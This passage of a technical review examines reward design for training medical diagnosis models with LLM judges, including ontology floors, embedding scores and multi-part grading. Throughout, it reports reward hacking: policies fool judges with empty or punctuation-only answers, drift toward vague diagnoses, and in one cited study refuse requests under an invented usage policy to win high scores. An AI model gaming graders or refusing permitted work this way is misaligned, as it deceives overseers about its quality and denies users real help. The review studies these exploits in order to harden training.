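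Blocking one pattern did not protect the judge for long. In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run, and the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 updates later than in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of these two runs. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run, as exposure predicted. In some runs, the policy later switched from the first pattern to one that the judge accepted even more often, which exposure at the start does not predict.

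### What exposure would imply for vague diagnoses

No published study appears to have measured exposure for a diagnosis judge, so what follows is an inference from the mathematics experiment. The rates in the table are invented, but the one for empty answers is close to the rate Lyu and colleagues measured. Each update has 144 answers, as in TrustMed-RL.

| Flawed answer | Share of the policy's answers | Share the judge accepts | Undeserved rewards per update |
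| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague category, such as "metastatic tumor" | 5% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Wrong subtype of the right disease | 10% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Empty answer | 0.01% | 80% | 0.01 |

The judge accepts empty answers more often than any other type of flawed answer, but the policy would almost never collect a reward for one. Vague categories have by far the highest exposure because the policy already writes them, without anyone planting them, and the judge often accepts them. Rewards for vague categories also add up across cases, whereas a wrong subtype is usually specific to one disease.

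Whether vague answers become more common depends on the other answers in the group. A vague answer gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. With an acceptance rate of 30 percent for the vague answer, its average advantage would be:

| Share of all answers to the case that the judge accepts | Average advantage of the vague answer |
| --- | --- |
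| 10% | +0.67 |
| 25% | +0.12 |
| 60% | −0.61 |

GRPO would make the policy vaguer on cases it usually gets wrong and more specific on cases it usually gets right. Policies that diagnose rare diseases mostly face hard cases. TrustMed-RL's policy was right about a quarter of the time before reinforcement learning, so growing vagueness would most likely appear in its hardest cases.

The experiment with blocked patterns suggests that if the check against wrong alternatives rules out "vascular tumor", the policy may move to a slightly narrower name that the check misses, such as "sarcoma" in the example above. A team would therefore have to measure exposure again after every change to the judge.

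The comparison with mathematics is limited, partly because a planted empty answer is the same short text on every problem, while a vague diagnosis is partly true and has to fit the case at least loosely. In the main runs, Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation below about 1.9 undeserved rewards per update, but that threshold comes from one small policy trained with particular settings. The ranking of flaws is more likely than the threshold to carry over to diagnosis.

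### Empty answers

A policy can earn rewards without giving an answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, in which the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only a phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge kept marking it correct.

They then tested a range of judges on ten such answers. Some were just punctuation or a blank space, and the others were words that introduce a solution without giving one. The tests covered mathematics and general knowledge questions, and the judges had the reference answers. The second column shows the share of these empty answers that each judge accepted, averaged over all the tests. The third shows each judge's agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

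| Judge | Empty answers accepted | Kappa with humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.90 |

A judge could agree well with people on ordinary answers and still accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 but accepted two thirds of the empty answers. The last row shows a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained on 160,000 ordinary gradings and 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. It learned to reject other kinds of empty answer too, without becoming less accurate on real ones.

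Simpler fixes were less reliable. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered the share of empty answers it accepted from 67 to 51 percent for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 13 to 40 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped more, cutting the larger model's rate from 88 percent to zero on grade-school arithmetic but only from 62 to 50 percent on one set of general questions. Several diagnosis judges, including those of Sanghvi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, already compare two disease names without seeing the case, which may partly protect them.

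Newer judges do much better, with exceptions. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 14 empty or deceptive answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5 percent of problems. Qwen3.6-35B rejected nearly all of them, but it accepted one, a lone punctuation mark, on 85 percent of problems. One such flaw can be enough for a policy to exploit the judge if the policy ever produces the symbol. These tests used mathematics prompts, so they do not show how the same models would treat an empty diagnosis. A short program that rejects answers without words would remove the crudest cases before they reach the judge.

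Training a medical model against a judge that checks evidence can also shrink its answers to almost nothing. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a policy that searches for evidence and answers biomedical questions. When the checker's signal was strong, the policy's answers became extremely short, it avoided searching, and finally its language broke down. One plausible reason is that a very short answer makes few claims for a checker to reject. Vague diagnoses have the same advantage because a broad name makes a less specific claim.

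### Judges that reason before grading

An obvious way to make a weak judge harder to exploit is to have it reason before it grades. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests without reference answers. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the true standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating the larger model's. The researchers then trained policies with rewards from each kind of judge.

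Training with judges that gave only a score led to ordinary reward hacking, in which the judges' rewards kept rising while the scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned produced a better-scoring policy than a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not. After fine-tuning, both kinds of judge agreed with the standard almost equally well, so tests before the policies were trained would not have predicted such a large difference. Giving the score-only judges a written rubric did not close the gap.

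But the policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to earn high scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores even though the scoring prompt already contained a rule against manipulative answers. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where the policy won about 90 percent of its creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

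A diagnosis judge with a reference label should be harder to fool this way, since a refusal does not name a disease. But the exploit also worked on judges that had taken no part in the policy's training, and that problem is more relevant here. Hua and colleagues tested their pathology policy with three judges that had not supplied its rewards, partly to guard against reward hacking. This helps if the judges have different weaknesses, but all three could still accept the same vague diagnosis. A physician reading a sample of the accepted answers would be more likely to notice that they have become vaguer.

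## Adding disease ontologies and other signals to the judge

A language model acting as a judge may not know that two names refer to the same rare disease, even though a disease database lists both. Several teams have therefore paired the judge with another source of evidence, such as a database lookup or a similarity score. These additions correct some errors but introduce others.

### A floor under the judge's grade

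Zhan and colleagues supplement the judge in TrustMed-RL with three disease ontologies: ORDO for rare diseases, MONDO, which merges disease entries from many sources, and MedGen, a US government database of genetic conditions. During training, a program consults them only if the judge's score is below 0.85, the cut-off for earning credit. The lookup can then set a minimum grade, the *ontology floor*:

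1. The program looks for the predicted diagnosis and the reference label among the names and synonyms in each ontology.
2. If at least two ontologies treat them as the same disease, the floor is FULL (1.00).
3. If only one ontology does, if one name is a subtype of the other, or if ORDO lists both as subtypes of one disease, the floor is CORE (0.85).
4. If the full names don't match, the program compares the core disease terms, which can also set a floor of CORE.
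5. Any other relation sets no floor.
6. The answer keeps the higher of the judge's grade and the floor.

Suppose the label is "IgA nephropathy", the policy answers "Berger's disease" and the judge finds no match. If two ontologies list the names as synonyms, the program inserts a FULL match, so the answer gets full credit instead of none.

The floor can only raise a grade, so it can't correct a judge that accepts "glomerular disease" for IgA nephropathy. Zhan and colleagues have a separate rule for false positives. If the judge accepts a match but the two names are identified with confidence in the ontologies as unrelated diseases, the credit drops from 1 to 0.5. This rule wouldn't lower the credit for "glomerular disease" either, because the two diseases are related. Most vague answers are true but incomplete, so they don't conflict with the ontologies.

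Halving the credit for a doubtful diagnosis also has less effect when no other diagnosis in the group is accepted. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so in a group of nine consultations, the doubtful diagnosis has an advantage of +2.83 whether it earns 1 or 0.5. It loses only the 20 percent boost that TrustMed-RL reserves for full-credit diagnoses. If one other consultation earns full credit, halving lowers the doubtful diagnosis's advantage from +1.87 to +1.00. The rule therefore works best on cases that the policy sometimes gets right.

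As Zhan and colleagues describe it, the floor also doesn't correct counting errors, because it raises the grade of a match without changing how many conditions the judge found. It can't correct the score for "TAR syndrome" if the judge counts two conditions in the full name and fully matches one of them, because that match already has the highest grade.

### What the floor changed on the ORDO pairs

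On the 100 pairs of disease names from ORDO, the floor cut the average error of GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training, from 0.169 to 0.017. The table shows the judge's mean reward for each kind of pair.

| Relation | Pairs | Target | Judge alone | With floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym | 20 | 1.00 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Prediction narrower than label | 20 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.850 |
| Prediction broader than label | 20 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.850 |
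| Sibling subtypes | 10 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.850 |
| Sibling disorders | 10 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All of the remaining error comes from sibling disorders. Two CORE grades in ten pairs would give the mean of 0.170. The judge had rejected all ten pairs, so the lookup created these false positives. Zhan and colleagues do not explain them, but the comparison of core terms may strip away a word that distinguishes the two diseases. The lookup uses fixed copies of the ontologies and always returns the same result for the same names, so these errors recur and do not average out in training.

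The test is partly circular, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. It sets the target at 1.00 when ORDO lists two names as synonyms, and the floor then looks up the same names in ORDO. A program without a language model might do about as well. GPT-4o alone gave no credit to any of the sibling subtypes but averaged 0.850 with the floor, so all ten of those grades came from the lookup. Removing ORDO from the floor would only partly solve this, because MONDO includes many entries from Orphanet, the catalogue behind ORDO.

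The result shows that the program can find names that ORDO contains and apply the rules to them. Names that a policy writes are harder to find, and the UMLS lookup in *The Patient Is Always Right?* often failed on model-written names.

About half of the net improvement comes from sibling subtypes. The floor raises a wrong subtype to CORE, which is normally enough for full credit. TrustMed-RL's rubric and judge prompt conflict on this point, and the floor applies the more lenient of the two. If the target for these ten pairs were 0, as under MeDxAgent's rules, GPT-4.1-mini's average error would be 0.101 without the floor and 0.102 with it. The floor would still correct low scores for correct synonyms and parent diseases, but it would add about as much error by giving credit to wrong subtypes and sibling disorders.

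The leniency also affects what the policy learns to investigate. If every listed subtype earns the same credit, ordering the genetic test that tells them apart doesn't increase the policy's reward.

### What the floor changed on disputed pairs

The second test used the 139 disputed pairs described earlier, whose reference grades came from two physicians and two language models. The floor made little difference on these pairs. The table gives each judge's results without and with the floor.

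| Judge | Mean error, ORDO pairs | Mean error, disputed pairs | Exact agreement, disputed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.169 → 0.017 | 0.334 → 0.321 | 46.0% → 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.392 → 0.017 | 0.377 → 0.351 | 42.4% → 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.159 → 0.019 | 0.333 → 0.314 | 46.0% → 46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.098 → 0.020 | 0.269 → 0.262 | 51.1% → 51.1% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 0.123 → 0.024 | 0.319 → 0.313 | 48.9% → 48.2% |
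| MedGemma-27B | 0.118 → 0.025 | 0.264 → 0.265 | 51.8% → 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.057 → 0.027 | 0.309 → 0.311 | 46.0% → 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.067 → 0.037 | 0.249 → 0.257 | 55.4% → 53.2% |

For GPT-4.1-mini, error on the disputed pairs fell by about as much as if two pairs had moved from no credit to a correct CORE grade. On the ORDO pairs, it fell by the equivalent of about 18 such changes. The ontologies may not contain the disputed names, or may record no relation between them that sets a floor. The physicians and models behind the reference grades may also have disagreed with the ontologies on some pairs.

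On the ORDO pairs, the floor nearly reversed the ranking of the judges. Gemma and Claude had the lowest errors without it and the highest with it, while GPT-4o-mini went from last to joint first. The floor removes false negatives, which are most of a strict judge's errors, but adds its own false positives to those a lenient judge already makes. On the disputed pairs, the floor lowered the error of all four GPT judges and Baichuan and raised that of Claude, Gemma and MedGemma, but these changes are small enough to depend on a few pairs.

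Zhan and colleagues take the two tests together as support for using GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini with the floor. The tests do support pairing a floor with a strict judge when the names are in the ontologies, but they provide little evidence of closer agreement with physicians. It is also unclear whether the floor improved the trained policy, because the published ablations remove parts of the sampling, the curriculum and the advantage calculation, but not the floor. Zhan and colleagues also used the same scoring procedure to select diagnostic examples for supervised training and to calculate the accuracy figures, so the lookup's mistakes could affect both of these as well as the reward.

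### Counting shared concepts

An ontology can also supply a reward of its own. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained small models on US medical exam questions with the answer options removed. They used UMLS, which gives every medical concept an identifier. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one identifier, while the blood thinners heparin and warfarin have different ones. A program called scispaCy finds the concepts in the policy's answer and in the reference, and the reward is their F1 score:

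F1 = 2 × shared concepts ÷ (concepts in the answer + concepts in the reference)

This is a Tversky score with equal weights for missed and extra concepts. If the reference contains one concept and the answer contains that one plus another, the reward is 0.67.

The total reward is 60 percent a language-model judge's score, 30 percent concept overlap, and 10 percent a score that falls when the answer repeats itself. The table shows results for Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on 500 test questions. Each trained result is an average of three runs. Token F1 measures how many words the response shares with the reference.

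| Training | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.560 | 0.070 |
| Supervised only | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge without concept overlap | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning, concept overlap without judge | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| Reinforcement learning, both | 0.700 | 0.202 |

The combination did best, but its 3-point lead in exact match over the judge without concept overlap is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The gain in token F1 is larger, but rewarding responses for sharing concepts with the reference also encourages them to share its words. The reported scores are also inconsistent with Tanna and Jindal's definitions of the two measures. A response that matches the reference word for word has a token F1 of 1, so 70 percent exact matches would put the average token F1 at 0.70 or more. The exact-match score probably counts any response that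 contains the reference answer as a match.

Unusually, the judge in this comparison receives the question and the response but not the reference. It assigns a probability to each score from 0 to 5, and the published formula gives a higher reward when the judge is more certain, whatever the score. A response would therefore get the same reward whether the judge put all its probability on 0 or on 5. Tanna and Jindal describe the aim as rewarding certainty about high scores, so the formula may be incomplete. If they used it as published, the ablation shows little about how much concept overlap would add to an ordinary judge with a reference label.

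For diagnoses, concept overlap would be stricter than the ontology floor. "Diabetes mellitus" and "type 1 diabetes" have different identifiers, so the broader answer would earn nothing. But like string matching, the method gives credit for a disease that the answer mentions only to rule it out. The program that finds the concepts also missed 33 percent of them on a labeled clinical sample, and 22 percent of those it reported were wrong.

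### Similarity scores

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can compare any two names without needing a list of diseases. *MediX-R1* (Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) combines an embedding model with a judge to train models that answer questions about medical images. The judge, Qwen3-4B, returns yes or no. The embedding reward is 1 if the answer's similarity to the reference is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The models also earn smaller rewards for correct formatting and for naming the type of image, such as an X-ray. The table gives average scores on a set of medical benchmarks, graded by a larger Qwen model.

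| Reward, besides formatting | Text questions | Image questions | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| String matching | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Embedding | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| Judge, embedding and image type | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

Training with the judge alone barely improved the overall score, and training with the embedding alone lowered it. Training with both scored at least 1.7 points higher than training with either one alone. This gain is modest, given that changing their relative weights moved the score by up to a point.

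The policy exploited both signals. The embedding model gave full reward to a single dash when the reference was "renal artery". The judge accepted a sentence that named the largest organ in the picture as "[insert your answer here…]" when the reference was "lung". Mullappilly and colleagues responded by combining the signals and withholding the embedding reward from answers that were very short or mostly punctuation.

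Adding an embedding score to the judge's verdict does not block an exploit. The verdict makes up about 52 percent of the total reward and the embedding score about 34 percent, so a wrong answer that fools only the judge still receives more than half. MediX-R1 compares five answers per question. Suppose one is correct and satisfies both signals, one fools only the judge, and three fail both. The advantages are then +1.65 for the correct answer, +0.69 for the exploit and −0.78 for each of the others, so GRPO would still reinforce the exploit, though less than the correct answer. If no answer is correct and the other four fail both signals, the exploit gets +2.0, the same as a lone correct answer would.

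In the published training curves, combining the two signals reduced the instability but did not end it. Mullappilly and colleagues credit the full reward with stable training, although the image-type signal, which they added last, makes up only 4.5 percent of it. Variation between training runs could explain part of that stability. They compared the reward designs using versions of the policy saved before exploitation began, so the benchmark scores don't show how much damage exploitation would have done.

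Similarity scores can also vary too little between answers to be useful. *Breaking Reward Collapse*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), describes ARMed, which rewards word overlap and similarity of meaning without using a judge. During training, its two similarity measures averaged 0.986 and 0.903 out of 1 with little spread, so right and wrong answers received nearly the same reward.

Their solution is a threshold T that follows a percentile of recent scores. A program rescales each score r relative to that threshold, then applies an S-shaped curve that exaggerates differences close to it:

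x = (r − T) ÷ (1 − T), limited to the range from −1 to 1

new reward = 0.5 × (1 + tanh(αx))

The constant α controls how steep the curve is and takes different values above and below the threshold. After this change, the two measures averaged 0.648 and 0.514, and their spread was about two to four times as large.

Liu and colleagues argue that scores in a narrow range produce weak updates, but stretching all the rewards equally would not change GRPO's advantages. The rescaling probably matters because the similarity score is only 40 percent of the total reward, so its small differences would otherwise be outweighed by larger differences in word overlap. The curve keeps the scores in order, so it cannot correct the similarity model when it rates type 2 diabetes closer to the label than a correct synonym.

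The ablation is less favorable than the headline results. Adding the original similarity scores to word overlap made little difference on average. Rescaling those scores raised the average by 1.1 points on the three test sets that resembled the training data and by 2.3 points on the three that did not. However, most of these sets are graded with a score built from the same measures as the reward. Two of the latter three are multiple-choice sets graded on accuracy, which fell from 48.1 to 47.3 percent on one and rose from 20.7 to 20.9 percent on the other. The 2.3-point gain therefore came almost entirely from the third set, which is graded with the reward's own measures.

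### Separate grades for correctness and specificity

A judge can also give several grades, so that an answer which is right but vague earns less than an exact one. Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026), in *MedUPS*, trained models to predict the next step in a published case, such as a test, a treatment or a suspected diagnosis. The judge, a DeepSeek model, gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four criteria:

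- Correct: the answer matches what the report describes next.
- Specific: it has the same level of detail as the reference.
- Grounded: the case so far supports it.
- Complete: it leaves out no essential part.

The reward gives these criteria weights of 3, 1, 2 and 1 and divides the weighted total by 14. The grades in this table are made up for illustration.

| Answer | Correct | Specific | Grounded | Complete | Reward |
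| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Right but vague | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.43 |

The vague answer scores about the same as a CORE match in TrustMed-RL. But this reward has no cut-off, so the exact answer always scores higher, which encourages specific answers. The judge is also given the case, so it can reject an answer that contradicts the patient's sex or test results. However, a wrong answer can score 0.43 for being detailed and plausible, so when every answer in a group is wrong, training reinforces the most plausible one.

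Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 55.2 to 66.7 percent for the largest of the three models, with 27 billion parameters, and by 10.6 and 6.6 points for the other two. Ben Shoham and colleagues did not test other weights or compare the four grades with a single verdict, so it is unclear what the separate grades contributed. Supervised training on the same material brought the largest model to 59.6 percent and the smallest to 50.0 percent, compared with 44.4 percent for the smallest under reinforcement learning.

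The judge used in training and the judge that produced these accuracy figures are both DeepSeek models. When Ben Shoham and colleagues had GPT-5.6 grade the same 500 answers from the largest trained model, accuracy fell from 67.2 to 58.0 percent. GPT-5.6 rejected 75 answers that the DeepSeek judge had accepted and accepted 29 it had rejected. The policy may have learned to write answers that DeepSeek models tend to accept, or GPT-5.6 may be stricter. Grading the untrained model's answers with both judges would help to tell these explanations apart. No clinician checked either judge's verdicts.

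### Penalties and multipliers

A reward can subtract points for a known unwanted behavior instead of adding a second signal. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalized two behaviors on multiple-choice medical questions: stating the answer without reasoning first, and writing long passages before the section reserved for reasoning. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and measured how often these behaviors appeared in answers to 200 test questions from each of two sources.

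| Model and test questions | Habit rate without penalties | With penalties | Accuracy without penalties | With penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, same source as training | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, new source | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same source as training | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, new source | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties worked for Qwen but not for Llama on new questions, and the samples are small. The habit rate comes from the same kind of detector as the penalties, so it would miss any new habit that replaced the old ones. A similar penalty for vague diagnoses would need a reliable way to detect them, such as Hua and colleagues' check against known wrong alternatives.

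TrustMed-RL multiplies its signals. The credit for a diagnosis depends on c, the share of the available image studies whose specialist reports the policy has obtained:

reward = credit × (0.10 + 0.90√c)

A correct diagnosis receives a reward of 0.10 if the policy obtained none of the reports, 0.55 if it obtained a quarter of them and 1.00 if it obtained all of them. A rejected diagnosis receives no reward however many reports the policy obtained, whereas in MediX-R1 the second signal can add to the reward without the first.

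During reinforcement learning, the share of available test findings that the policy obtained rose from 57 to 73 percent. When Zhan and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct only if the model had also obtained at least half of the findings, TrustMed-RL scored 32.5 percent and GPT-4o 25.7 percent. Without this condition, GPT-4o is slightly ahead. They did not train a version without the multiplier, so other parts of the training may explain some of the increase in findings obtained.

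The multiplier reduces the reward for lucky guesses but does not correct the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly accepts "metastatic tumor" after a full investigation, that answer receives 1.00, while an exact diagnosis based on a quarter of the reports receives 0.55.

### Judges that look up evidence

The ontology floor helps only when both names are in a database. A judge that can search medical texts could also handle unlisted names, or check whether two subtypes require different treatment. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a verifier, Med-TIV. It reads a question and a model's step-by-step reasoning, searches a collection of medical texts as many times as necessary, and decides whether the reasoning contains an error. It does not see the reference answer.

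Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter verifier with reinforcement learning. It earned a reward when its verdict matched the known label for a piece of reasoning and its output followed the required format. Each round used 20,000 examples, half of them correct, and excluded any that the verifier always or never judged correctly, because these would have produced no advantage.

They then used Med-TIV to choose among up to 32 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. This raised accuracy over the model alone by 23.5 percent on one set of exam questions and by 32 percent on a harder set. Med-TIV also matched the accuracy of earlier medical reward models with an eighth as many sampled answers.

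Training is more likely to exploit a verifier's errors than choosing among finished answers is. When the verifier only chooses, the model that writes the answers doesn't change, so it can't learn which mistakes the verifier misses. Searching would also slow training, since the judge has to grade every consultation. Searching only when the judge's verdict conflicts with the ontologies would reduce the delay.

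### Which designs have faced a policy in training

Every design here except Med-TIV supplied rewards to a policy, but the teams differed in whether they reported exploits and in how independently they checked the results.

| Design | Exploits reported | Check outside the reward's own scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ontology floor (TrustMed-RL) | None | None of whether diagnoses matched labels |
| Concept overlap | Padding and repetition | Word overlap with the reference |
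| Judge and embedding (MediX-R1) | A lone dash and a fill-in-the-blank sentence | Other language-model judges |
| Rescaled similarity (ARMed) | Repeating answers that had earned high rewards | Multiple-choice accuracy on two sets |
| Four separate grades (MedUPS) | None | Two other judges, for one trained model |
| Format penalties | The two habits they penalize | Multiple-choice accuracy |

An empty entry for exploits is weak evidence that a signal is safe, because the team may not have looked for any. Tanna and Jindal expect concept overlap to be harder to exploit than a learned reward, but they left a deliberate test to future work. The most direct evidence of exploits comes from Mullappilly and colleagues, who published examples of answers that fooled each signal.

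The most useful experiment on the ontology floor would be to train the same policy with and without it. Physicians could then check whether the policy trained with the floor names the wrong subtype or a sibling disorder more often, since the lookup gives credit for such answers even when the judge rejects them.
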